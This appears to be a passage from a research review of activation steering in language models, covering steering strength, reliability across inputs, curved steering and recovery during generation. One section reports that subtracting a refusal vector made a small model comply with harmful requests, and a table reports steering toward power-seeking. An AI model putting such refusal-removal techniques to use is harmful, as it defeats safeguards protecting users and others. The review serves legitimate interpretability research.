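They also conclude that the basins play an active role in the model's computation. The experiment shows that the speed map contains useful information about the right strength. But a speed minimum is where small errors in the angle change the output least. Steering there would make sense even if the layers never pulled an activation toward it, so the gain could come from either a basin of attraction or a plateau. A more direct test would remove the barrier while keeping the steering direction, perhaps by freezing the MLPs as Shinkle and Heimersheim did, and check whether the best strength changes.

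The comparison also left out methods that adjust the strength without using basins. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) describes one that weakens steering when an activation already aligns with the desired behaviour, and weakens or stops it when the prompt is unlike the examples used to build the steering vector. The first adjustment resembles the way the adaptive method leaves Chinese activations unsteered, but it requires no map of the space.

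### Angle and norm

A fixed push affects tokens unequally for a simple geometric reason. Suppose an activation of length 10 is at right angles to the steering direction. A push of 5.8 gives it a cosine of 0.5 with that direction, while the same push gives an activation of length 20 a cosine of only 0.28. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, calculate the push that each token needs to reach a chosen cosine t:

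m = r (t √(1 − c²) / √(1 − t²) − c)

Here r is the activation's length, c is its original cosine with the steering direction, and the steering vector has length 1. The first activation in the example needs a push of 5.8 to reach a cosine of 0.5, 9.8 to reach 0.7, and 20.6 to reach 0.9.

They steered seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters toward truthfulness, positive sentiment and non-toxic language, at a layer three quarters of the way through each model. First they checked whether the activations encoded these concepts in their direction or their length. For one sentiment dataset in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a linear probe classified 92.5% of examples correctly from the whole activation, 92.4% from its direction alone and 53.4% from its length alone. Results for the other models and datasets were similar, with accuracy from length alone close to chance. This supports using rotations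 to look for basins, at least for these concepts.

The length of an activation also matters. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated every activation to the same cosine, then either kept its original length or made it 20% longer. They measured the change in the steered behaviour, in percentage points, and the factor by which perplexity on ordinary text increased.

| Target cosine | Perplexity factor, original length | Perplexity factor, 20% longer | Behaviour, original length | Behaviour, 20% longer |
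|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.59 | +0.84 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.03 | +6.02 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.72 | +7.33 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.45 | +4.83 |

These results show overshooting, since raising the cosine from 0.3 to 0.5 hardly improves the behaviour but makes the damage several times worse, and at 0.7 the behaviour itself deteriorates. The extra length reduces the damage most when the rotation is large, but the damage is still severe, with an 84-fold increase in perplexity. These are averages over models and datasets, so they can't show whether individual tokens have sharp thresholds.

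Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more room for information unrelated to the steered concept. Lengthening an activation also reduces the influence of later blocks. Because each block normalises its input, it computes nearly the same output from a longer activation, but that output makes up a smaller share of the sum. Reducing the influence of the last quarter of the layers in this way improved the text, which suggests that those layers were adding to the damage rather than repairing it. This is only an inference, because nobody has measured their individual contributions in this experiment.

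Rotating every token's activation to the same angle, while keeping its length constant, also steers effectively. With a cosine of 0.5, this achieved the best behaviour score of the methods that Aparin and Gaintseva compared, but it greatly increased perplexity. It would therefore be a good comparison for the adaptive method of Finlayson and colleagues. If equal angles worked just as well for steering into Chinese, the speed map would be unnecessary.

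The angle may also matter for a failure that *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports. In a model with 2 billion parameters, steering along sparse autoencoder features failed at layer 24, where the text became incoherent. The paper attributes this to a larger push, because activations had a norm of about 188 at that layer and 75 at layer 22, so the same coefficient produced a push about 2.5 times as large. But if the push and the activation are both 2.5 times as long, the activation turns by about the same angle as at layer 22. The failure might instead occur because fewer layers remain after layer 24.

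### A threshold from log-odds alone

In their log-odds account, Bigelow and colleagues treat the model as holding a belief about which concept applies, such as the persona it should adopt. Examples in the prompt are evidence for the concept, and steering changes the prior, which is the belief before any evidence. With steering strength m and N examples, their formula is

log-odds = a m + b + k N^q

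Here b is the starting value, and a is the effect of one unit of steering. Both k and q describe the effect of the examples, and q is below 1 because each new example adds less than the one before.

To test the formula, they showed Llama 3.1 8B example answers from a persona with an unusual outlook, such as a psychopath or a narcissist, and then asked whether it would say various statements. They combined 29 steering strengths with 25 different numbers of examples, and averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random sequences of examples for each combination. They then fitted the formula's four parameters for each persona and predicted the results for steering strengths left out of the fit. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities. Results were similar for Llama 3.1 70B.

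Suppose a = 2, b = −6, k = 1 and q = 0.5. Without steering, the persona's answer becomes the more likely one at 36 examples, because √36 = 6 cancels the starting value. A steering strength of 1 reduces this number to 16, and a strength of 2 reduces it to 4. With 16 examples in the prompt, the probability of the persona's answer is 12% at strength 0, 50% at strength 1 and 88% at strength 2. If the model always gives its most likely answer, its behaviour switches completely at strength 1, although nothing inside it changes abruptly. The percentages of Chinese and non-Chinese output in the language experiment are also based only on the most likely token, so they would also show a smooth change as a jump.

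The formula predicts these crossover points well, with a correlation of 0.97 in the main experiments. But a model with basins could have the same crossover points. Examples might move the undisturbed activation closer to a boundary, so that less steering would take it across. If the activation's position after N examples were −6 + √N and each unit of steering moved it by 2, it would cross a boundary at zero at exactly the same combinations of steering strength and number of examples.

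The average over prompts can change smoothly even if every prompt switches abruptly from one answer to the other, because each prompt can switch at a different steering strength. If those strengths follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, with a centre of 3 and a scale of 0.5, the share of prompts that have switched rises along exactly the curve that the log-odds formula gives when a = 2, b = −6 and there are no examples. Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages, and they note that their model describes these better than raw data. Their results therefore show that a smooth belief is enough to explain average behaviour, but they don't exclude a sharp boundary for each prompt.

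### Damage from overshooting without basins

A theory of steering without basins must also explain why steering too strongly does harm. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse a simplified model in which only one linear step separates the steered activation from the token scores. No later layers can pull the activation towards a basin. As steering strength increases, each token's score changes at a constant rate that differs between tokens.

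Suppose an experimenter steers such a model toward joy, and its possible outputs are "table", "smiled" and "joy". Their scores start at 0, −2 and −6, and each unit of steering adds 0, 1 and 2 respectively.

| Strength | "table" | "smiled" | "joy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 12% | 88% |

The most natural cheerful word is most likely at a moderate steering strength. Beyond that, the model increasingly outputs "joy" even where it doesn't fit the sentence, although every score changes at a steady rate. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probability of most tokens in their model rises to a peak and then falls. The total probability of the steered concept keeps rising along an S-shaped curve.

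They found both patterns in eleven language models, though the S-shaped curve sometimes failed when punctuation became the most likely output. They also prove that a perfectly trained model's prediction error increases with the square of the steering strength when the strength is small, so any amount of steering does some harm. If layers erased the effect of weak steering, the error curve should be flat near zero strength. The measured curves are U-shaped there in all eleven models, but a narrow flat region could be hard to distinguish from the bottom of a parabola, especially after averaging over a million tokens.

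For real transformers, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that extreme steering makes the output independent of the prompt. As steering strength grows, the steering vector becomes much larger than everything else in the residual stream. The final normalization then removes its length, so only its direction affects the token scores. Similarly, Bigelow and colleagues found that at large strengths, the probability of the persona's answer went back toward 50%, even after many examples. The persona's answer was "yes" for half their questions and "no" for the other half, so a model that ignored the question and always answered with the same mixture of yes and no would average exactly 50%.

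Another explanation is that steering pushes activations off the manifold of natural ones. *Why Steering Works* (2026) represents this with a factor that decreases steadily as steering gets stronger in either direction, "without committing to a specific underlying geometry". The decrease is an assumption of the model, and even a good fit would not show whether the activation has drifted away from all natural text or crossed into the wrong basin. A crossing should be distinguishable from drift in individual prompts, because the text would go wrong suddenly, at a strength that varies from prompt to prompt.

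### Measurements that would separate the accounts

The two accounts make different predictions about single prompts and about the layers between the push and the output. A third possibility is a plateau without return, where a weak push stays in the residual stream but doesn't affect what the later layers compute.

| Measurement | Basins of attraction | Plateaus without return | Linear log-odds |
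|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds for one prompt as strength increases | nearly flat, then a jump | nearly flat, then a jump | straight line |
| Same push at an earlier layer | sharper jump | sharper jump | still a straight line |
| Displacement that a weak push leaves in later layers | shrinks toward zero | remains | remains |
| Two weak pushes several layers apart | erased one after the other | can add up | add up |

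Researchers often record the quantity in the first row but then reduce it to a single number. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), for example, steerability is the slope of the best-fit line through the average log-odds at different strengths. A straight line and a step can have the same fitted slope. If the log-odds at five equally spaced strengths are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, the slope is 2. It is also about 2 if they are −3.3, −3.3, 0, 3.3 and 3.3. Plotting the curve for each prompt would take little extra work and would avoid both this problem and the problem of averaging.

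Shinkle and Heimersheim found that the threshold in GPT-2 Large sharpens with depth, which counts against a response that is linear throughout. However, they moved activations between two texts and measured distances between activations, whereas Bigelow and colleagues steered toward a persona and measured answers. Both results could be right if steering in the middle of a model leaves too few layers to sharpen the threshold. A convenient check would be to record the log-odds of Chinese against English along the circle on which Finlayson and colleagues measured speed in their language experiment, and see whether the log-odds jump at the barrier or change linearly across it.

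A jump alone would not distinguish between the first two columns of the table. That requires measuring the distance between the steered and unsteered activations at every later layer, for a push just below the threshold.

### Do strong pushes overcome correction?

Some experiments need very strong steering. In work by Templeton and others, researchers had to amplify a feature to as much as ten times its highest normal value. Patrawala and colleagues, who cite this work, suggest that the push may have to exceed what the next layer can correct, but they did not test this on steering.

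Correction by the next layer creates a threshold only if there is a limit to how much the layer can remove. If it always removes half of a push, doubling the strength makes up for the loss and there is no threshold. If it always removes the whole push, no strength is enough. But if it can remove at most 3 units, a push of 2 disappears, a push of 4 leaves 1 unit and a push of 10 leaves 7. Beyond this threshold the effect grows steadily, whereas crossing a basin boundary produces a jump. The opposition weakened when Patrawala and colleagues more than doubled a layer's contribution, which suggests that there may be such a limit.

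Correction between adjacent layers can't be the only obstacle to steering. Patrawala and colleagues found no systematic opposition between adjacent layers in the Phi family, yet Bigelow and colleagues found that steering had no clear effect in one of its members, phi-4-mini-instruct. Bigelow and colleagues note that the steering vector may have been poor, or that the model may not represent these personas linearly. A weak or badly aimed vector could also explain why other models need so much amplification.

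Patrawala and colleagues propose using the next layer's Jacobian to find steering directions that the layer doesn't cancel. The same approach could test their explanation. An experimenter could split a steering vector into the part that the next layer cancels and the part that it preserves or strengthens, then scale both to the same length. If steering has to be strong because the next layer corrects it, the first part should need a much larger push to change behaviour by the same amount. The two parts may also differ in how closely they relate to the concept, so the comparison would need many concepts and a control with random directions, some that the next layer cancels and some that it preserves or strengthens.

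## Reliability of steering vectors and representation edits across inputs and models

A steering vector can make a behaviour more common on average while making it less likely for many individual inputs. Early studies mostly reported averages for one or two models, which hid these failures. Some failures may occur because the push is too small to cross a basin boundary, but others look more like pushes in the wrong direction.

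### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested steering on individual inputs from 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions. Each question had one answer that showed a target behaviour and one that didn't. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat with difference-of-means vectors at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured the slope of the target answer's log-odds against strength. For some inputs the slope was negative, so steering toward the behaviour made it less likely. Tan and colleagues call these inputs anti-steerable. They made up almost half of the inputs in many of the datasets that were hardest to steer.

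If about half the inputs move the wrong way, the result is ambiguous, because a vector unrelated to the behaviour would also do this. But in some datasets the slopes formed two clusters, one of them below zero, so a whole group of inputs moved the wrong way.

The format of the answers explained part of this variation. Tan and colleagues randomised whether the target answer was A or B so that the vector wouldn't just encode a letter. The models were still easier to steer toward one letter than the other, and which letter was easier differed between datasets. The same was true of "Yes" and "No". These accidental factors accounted for much of the variation between inputs in some datasets and very little in others.

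Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested 36 similar datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat, using 250 examples to build each vector and 500 to evaluate it. Steering shifted the model the wrong way on about a third of the inputs, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. The researchers also built vectors from seven types of prompt, some with worked examples or an instruction to show the behaviour. These vectors often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but performed about equally well.

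Steering worked best when the training examples shifted activations in similar directions. Suppose that showing the behaviour moves the activation by (3, 0) in two thirds of the examples and by (−1, 0) in the rest. The average difference is about (1.7, 0), so the steering vector pushes the last third of the inputs away from their targets. Braun and colleagues found that higher cosine similarity between each example's activation difference and the average predicted larger effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. A cleaner separation along the vector between activations with and without the behaviour also predicted both.

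Undershooting a basin boundary doesn't explain anti-steerable inputs well, because a push that is too short should leave the behaviour roughly unchanged. Overshooting could reverse the behaviour, but only at high strengths. The curves Tan and colleagues recorded for each input could show whether weak pushes already shift the behaviour in the wrong direction.

### Results across 36 models

The two models in the 2024 study largely agreed on which datasets were steerable. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues found much less agreement in *Steering off Course* (2025), which tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Several families showed no improvement, or got worse, even after extensive tuning. None of the three methods is ordinary difference-of-means steering, so its failure rates may differ.

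DoLa adjusts the output probabilities instead of the activations. It favours tokens whose probability has grown most between an earlier layer and the last one, on the theory that factual knowledge emerges in the later layers. On single-answer questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it raised the accuracy of the original Llama 7B from 26% to 32%. Accuracy rose for one of the nine other models, stayed the same for five and fell for three. Da Silva and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to start rising at the same layer, so comparing the last layer with an earlier one provides little information.

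The other two methods are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt, such as pairs of words and their antonyms. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on such prompts, and the experimenter adds it to the residual stream. A task vector is a whole activation from a prompt with five examples, and it replaces the activation in a prompt that has none. Da Silva and colleagues tested both on 11 tasks and compared each model's accuracy with its accuracy when given five real examples. The table gives the percentage of model-task pairs that passed each level.

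| Share of five-example accuracy | Function vector, default settings | Function vector, tuned | Task vector, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

The tuned results are a best case, because they use the best number of heads, strength and layer for each pair. Da Silva and colleagues looked for causes in the models' architecture and stages of training but found no clear pattern. Models with at least 13 billion parameters all responded reasonably well to task vectors. Instruction-tuned models responded better than their base versions to function vectors but worse to task vectors.

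Task vectors are a useful check on the basin account because the inserted activation comes from a real prompt. If that activation lies in the right basin, there is no boundary left to cross and the strength needs no tuning. Yet in 31% of pairs, even the best layer recovered at most half of the accuracy. The model may spread information about the task across several tokens or layers, so one activation doesn't carry enough of it. Results from Mistral 7B give some support for this. A function vector for naming capital cities had little effect with fewer than 128 attention heads, about 10% of the total, and kept improving up to 512.

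### Erasing a direction and clamping a feature

Unlike vector addition, the other kinds of edit move different activations by different amounts, so the basin account's predictions for them differ.

Erasing a direction removes whatever an activation has along it:

h' = h − (h · v) v

where v has length 1. The activation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4) if v is (1, 0). The size of the push therefore depends on the activation, and the experimenter has no strength to tune. Zero isn't always a neutral value, though. If harmless requests read about 4 along a refusal direction and harmful ones about 10, erasing the direction puts both below anything natural. Setting the reading to 4 would avoid this.

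If the state stays within its original basin after a concept is erased, the basin account predicts that later layers will restore the concept. Later layers can also write it again from other tokens without a basin, and self-repair would have a similar effect. Erasing the direction at every layer prevents all three, so it can't be used to tell which one would have restored the concept.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) reports a related experiment on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct that subtracted a fixed refusal vector instead of erasing the direction completely. Subtracting the vector at layer 0 left the printed responses to harmful requests unchanged, while subtracting it at layer 13 of 16 made the model comply. At four times that strength or more, the text became repetitive. The model has hardly begun to process the request at layer 0, so it may have computed the refusal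 only in later layers, which would look like restoration.

Clamping sets a feature to a chosen value c:

h' = h + (c − f) d

Here f is the feature's current strength and d is its direction. If c is 10, an activation with strength 2 gets a push of 8, while one with strength 9 gets a push of 1. Both end at 10, so clamping should undershoot and overshoot less often than adding a vector. It can still miss if the boundary's position depends on other features, and a high c can push the activation outside the natural range. Comparing clamping with addition at the same average push would test the prediction.

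Clamping usually relies on a sparse autoencoder, which introduces errors. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that activations rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder differ measurably from the originals. Adding only the change in the feature, as in the formula above, avoids this error but doesn't ensure that the model uses the feature. In GPT-2 small, activations assembled from sparse autoencoder features were also less stable than natural ones.

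### Swapping a subspace

A subspace swap takes part of an activation from another run:

h' = h + P(s − h)

where s is the activation from the other run and P keeps only the part that lies in the chosen subspace. Each part of the result comes from a real text, but the combination may not. For example, suppose that all natural activations of some class lie within a distance of 1 from a centre at (0, 0). Both (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) qualify. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (0.9, 0.9), at a distance of 1.27. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that, in a setting like this, trying all such swaps must eventually produce an unnatural state. It also found a measurable shift away from natural activations with Boundless DAS, a method that learns which subspace to swap.

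If activations have attractor basins, later layers could pull a partly swapped activation back to its original state, undoing the edit, or on to the state that supplied the swapped part, completing it. The output alone can't show that either happened, because a swap can change the answer through a route the model doesn't normally use.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 in one run and −1 in another, but no later layer reads it. Later layers read the second coordinate, which is 0 in both runs. Replacing the second run's component along the diagonal (1, 1) with the first run's changes the second run's activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output changes because the second coordinate is now 1, a value it never takes without the edit. An experimenter might conclude that the diagonal carries the information that distinguishes the runs, although the model never used it.

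*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) recounts a dispute over this problem. Makelov and others showed that a subspace swap can succeed through a dormant pathway, and Wu and others questioned how often this happens in practice. Unnatural states can also be harmless, for example when they differ from natural ones only in ways that later layers ignore. To test methods for detecting the harmful cases, the paper modifies real models by adding pathways that have no effect on ordinary benchmark prompts, so researchers know in advance which swaps work for the wrong reason.

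### Learned low-rank edits

Representation finetuning, or ReFT, leaves the model's weights alone and trains a small edit to its activations. A version called LoReFT uses

h' = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The matrix R projects the activation h onto a few directions, and Wh + b gives the new values along those directions. Training adjusts R, W and b until the model gives the desired outputs. The new values depend on h, so the edit can move the activations for different inputs by different amounts and in different directions within the subspace that R defines.

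Training measures an edit's effect at the model's output, after the later layers have processed it. An edit that those layers reverse would not improve the output, so training should favour edits that survive. Nothing in training favours natural activations, unless unnatural ones make the output worse on the training examples.

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 steering methods on two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts and 15 measures of success and side effects. The methods included difference-of-means vectors, sparse autoencoder features, LoReFT, prompting and ordinary finetuning. Edits that required training tended to have better trade-offs than those that didn't. This fits the prediction that training finds edits that survive, but it would also happen if difference-of-means vectors were poor estimates of the right direction.

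No activation-editing method produced the target concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects. On the larger model, one learned method raised the concept score by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, with an average normalised loss of 0.12 on the other measures. With prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the edits often kept their effect, but the responses became less fluent and less relevant. Yang and colleagues made all single-layer edits at layer 20, which may not have suited every method or concept.

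The side effects of steering are sometimes small. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested three kinds of steering on Llama 3.3 70B, and the most robust kept the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, within about 3 points of its unsteered score.

The side effects of steering are hard to predict from the steering vectors themselves. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. Similarity between the steering directions explained at most 23% of the pattern. Some effects were also asymmetric, with steering behaviour A increasing B but steering B reducing A. This rules out a simple linear account in which the strength of a behaviour depends on the activation's component along its steering direction, because both effects would then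 depend on the dot product of the two directions and have the same sign.

### Steering along curved paths

If natural activations lie on a curved surface, steering them in a straight line will move them off it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, tested this with questions like "What day is four days after Monday?" The researchers averaged Llama 3.1 8B's layer-28 activations over all questions with the same answer. The seven averages formed a rough circle with the days in order, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve through them.

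They then replaced the model's activation with points along a path from one day's average activation to another's. When the path followed the curve, the most likely answer moved from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and so on, whereas a straight path made probability jump between days that aren't neighbours. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* notes that the straight path also produced tokens that weren't days at all.

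Each path's score measures how far the model's outputs strayed from those it gives naturally. For days of the week, the score was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the line, and for people's ages it was 5.21 and 13.49. Across four tasks, which also included months and letters, scores were lower along the curves by a factor of 2.8 on average.

Both paths have the same endpoints, so the curve's advantage is limited to the states between them. These states matter if an experimenter wants an intermediate value or can't push all the way to the target. It is less clear what the intermediate states would be for a behaviour such as refusal.

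The straight path also tests whether later layers attract activations back to the circle. On an ideal circle, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday lies close to the centre, in the direction halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. If later layers pulled it to the nearest part of the circle, the model would answer Tuesday or Wednesday. The jumps and unrelated tokens suggest that later layers don't do this. However, few layers remain after layer 28, so the same test at an earlier layer would be more informative.

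The researchers also worked backwards, searching for activations that would make the outputs change naturally from one day to another. The resulting path was closer to the fitted curve (R² = 0.77) than to a straight line (R² = 0.42). They searched only within 32 of the 64 dimensions used to fit the curve, which makes a match easier to find.

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied curved paths to behaviours that have no natural order. The method maps activations into a new space whose coordinates include squares or cubes and products of the original ones. It takes the difference of means there, moves each activation along it, maps the result back, and restores the part of the activation that the mapping left out. A straight step in the new space becomes a curved one in activation space, with a direction and length that depend on the starting point.

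The first four rows of the table show the largest increase in the probability of the target answer, in percentage points. The last four show the increase in a trait score, which another model assigns out of 100.

| Behaviour | Phi 3.5 mini, straight | Phi 3.5 mini, curved | Llama 3.2 1B, straight | Llama 3.2 1B, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
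| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

Curved steering did better than straight steering in 10 of 16 comparisons, worse in five and equally well in one. Its clearest advantage was on multiple-choice questions, but the straight vectors for those questions may have been unusually poor. Straight steering barely affected Phi's answers to them, although it strongly changed the tone of Phi's writing.

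Raval and colleagues attribute the gains to curvature. In artificial data, the two methods performed similarly on nearly flat surfaces, and curved steering did better as the curvature increased. Their evidence that real activations are curved is weaker. They trained autoencoders to compress activations and divided the distance between two points along the learned surface by the straight-line distance between their compressed codes. But this ratio can exceed 1 without curvature, since a decoder that doubled all distances would give a ratio of 2 everywhere on a flat surface.

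They also clustered the activations that lacked the target behaviour and computed a separate steering vector for each cluster. These vectors differed considerably from the overall one, which would help explain why a single vector pushes some inputs the wrong way. But their example was corrigibility in Llama, the only multiple-choice case in which curved steering did worse. Different inputs may well need different directions, though curved steering doesn't always find them.

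### Distance, estimation or representation

Steering can fail because the push is too weak or too strong, because the vector is a poor estimate, or because no single direction represents the concept. Finlayson and colleagues provide the best evidence on strength, from an experiment on steering from English into Chinese. Compared with a tuned fixed strength, choosing the best strength for each token in hindsight removed 60% of the non-Chinese outputs on Wikipedia and 52% on web text. Choosing in hindsight also picks up some successes by luck, so these percentages are upper limits on the share of failures caused by a wrong strength. The remaining failures must have had another cause, at least with this vector and layer.

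A poorly estimated steering vector can appear to be applied too weakly. If rotating an activation 30 degrees toward a concept direction moves it off the plateau, a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.7 to that direction needs a rotation of about 46 degrees, assuming that the rest of the vector has no effect. That rotation also adds an unrelated component about as large as the useful one. A poor estimate should therefore require more strength and cause more side effects than a cleaner one.

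Random sampling error probably isn't the main problem in the multiple-choice studies. Braun and colleagues found that vectors from 5 to 30 examples varied widely, but vectors from repeated samples of 200 to 500 examples were almost identical, with cosine similarities above 0.99. More data of the same kind wouldn't have changed these larger-sample vectors much, yet steering still shifted a third of the inputs in the wrong direction. The vectors could still contain a consistent error, such as a bias toward one answer format.

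*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis based on the same line of work, concludes that a single vector is too simple to approximate many behaviours. Scattered activation differences fit this view, but they would also appear if a dataset mixed several behaviours, each with its own direction. Steering with a separate vector for each group of similar inputs would help to distinguish these explanations.

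Billa tried to predict when steering would fail by using the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to each earlier layer's activation to see which token it makes most likely. Across 24 simple concept families, such as Europe against Asia, steering worked better when the logit lens gave the right answer more often. The rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that the lens never detected and that steering didn't affect. Without the weakest concepts, the correlation fell to 0.52 in Gemma 2 2B but was still 0.84 in Llama 3.1 8B.

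In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small neural network could recover most of the answers, but the logit lens recovered none and steering had no effect. Billa concludes that the model represents these concepts nonlinearly there. But a linear classifier also separated the target answers from the others with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, so the information seems to have been available along some direction, but not one that leads to the right output token. A concept can be linearly readable and still not respond to steering, for instance if later layers take the answer from another token.

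Billa also measured how much small random pushes changed the token scores. Steering worked worst at the layers where these pushes had the most effect, with correlations from −0.73 to −0.99. If basins were erasing the steering vector, random pushes should have had little effect there too. But the effect is measured per unit of push length, and activations tend to be shorter in earlier layers, so the same push rotates them further.

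The most common failure in Billa's analysis, at 30% to 90% of cases, involved activations that pointed away from the steering direction. Billa takes this as a sign that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. But these activations also start further from the target, so the steering may have been too weak to reach it.

When steering fails on some inputs, an experimenter could raise the strength for those inputs alone to test whether it was too low. If no strength works, they could try a vector computed from similar inputs, which would help if the original direction was wrong. Finally, they could replace the whole activation with one from a prompt that does produce the behaviour. If that fails too, the behaviour probably depends on other tokens or layers, and a better vector at the same position is unlikely to help.

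## Recovery from steering while text is being generated

Many steering tests measure only the next token or a short answer. In a longer response, each new token depends on the tokens already generated. So even without a basin within the layers, a change that persists through all the layers can disappear a few sentences later, and a change to one token can affect everything after it.

### Generated text and cached states

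Steering changes which tokens the model picks and also the keys and values that attention heads compute for the steered token. The model caches these keys and values, and every later token can attend to them. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes the effect of steering as spreading up through the remaining layers and forward into later tokens.

The key-value cache can preserve a steering push even if later layers correct it. Suppose an experimenter steers one token at layer 10, and the next ten layers gradually remove the push. The keys and values cached at those layers still contain part of it, so it can affect later tokens that attend to the steered one.

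Over a long response, though, this effect tends to fade. An attention head takes a weighted average of the tokens' values, so a steered token affects the result in proportion to its weight. If the head attended to all tokens equally, one steered token would supply 10% of the average in a 10-token context and 0.1% in a 1,000-token context. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) shows how a stronger push at one token can replace weaker pushes at several. If four steered tokens have weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, a push of 1 at each adds 0.5 to the average. A push of 2.5 at the last token alone adds the same amount, as long as it doesn't change the attention weights.

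The effect of generated text may not fade this way. Suppose steering raises the chance that a response opens with "Sorry" from 1% to 90%, and 95% of responses that open with "Sorry" go on to refuse. At least 85% of responses will then be refusals, even if the experimenter stops steering after the first word.

Zhu and Zhu tested such brief steering on four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Steering only one or five tokens, starting with the last token of the prompt, often kept much of the effect of steering every token and did less damage to the model's general abilities. It even affected the format of the final answer to a mathematics problem, which came after all the reasoning. Zhu and Zhu say their experiments can't show whether the effect persisted through the altered representations or through the generated text. The same uncertainty applies to the refusal that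 Finlayson and colleagues produced by moving a single token's activation.

*VERS* (2026) describes a way to separate the two. The experimenters steered reasoning models at paragraph breaks, partly to reduce expressions of doubt. They ran 789 finished answers through the model twice with identical tokens, once with the steering and once without. Between the breaks, the two runs could differ only because of the cache, and they differed very little. Paragraph breaks made up about 3–5% of the tokens, so the cache may matter more when an experimenter steers every token. Running Zhu and Zhu's responses through the model in the same way would show how much of their effect depends on the cache.

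A model can also recover by reading what it has written, because the original question is still in the context. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) tested this by inserting text into models' reasoning without directly editing their activations. The models could often still reach the right answer, but inserting random text frequently made the rest of their reasoning more than 50% longer.

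Such recovery can resemble a return to an attractor even when no layer moves activations back toward one. For example, if a model has a 10% chance of returning to the topic after each off-topic sentence, about 65% of responses will have returned within ten sentences, and the average relevance across responses will rise smoothly.

### Restarts while steering continues

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied models that return to the topic while still being steered. They gave five models 38 prompts, such as a request to explain how to organize a closet, and boosted an unrelated sparse autoencoder feature at every generated token. They excluded features that were highly active in normal answers to the prompt, and abstract features, whose effects are harder to recognise as off topic. For each feature, they looked for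 a steering strength at which the model's first attempts averaged 30 out of 100 for relevance.

Claude 4.5 Haiku judged the responses and counted a new attempt only when the response contained an explicit restart, such as "wait, that's not right". In one example, the experimenters asked Llama 3.3 70B about probability and steered it toward body positions. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75, although the second included an irrelevant reference to refraction.

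Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 responses and improved its score in 3.8%. The four smaller models, from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, restarted successfully in less than 1% of responses. The study included only one large model, so the difference could come from size, architecture or training. Steering Llama 3.3 70B with vectors made from random Wikipedia articles gave a similar rate of 3.6%, so the effect doesn't depend on sparse autoencoder features.

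The models never restarted in 7,892 trials without steering. They therefore don't restart habitually on these prompts, but their unsteered answers were already on topic, so they had little to correct.

McKenzie and colleagues also varied the steering strength, using the same value for every feature. Successful restarts peaked at 1.0% of responses, at a strength slightly below the usual threshold. This was lower than 3.8% because a single strength was too weak for some features and too strong for others.

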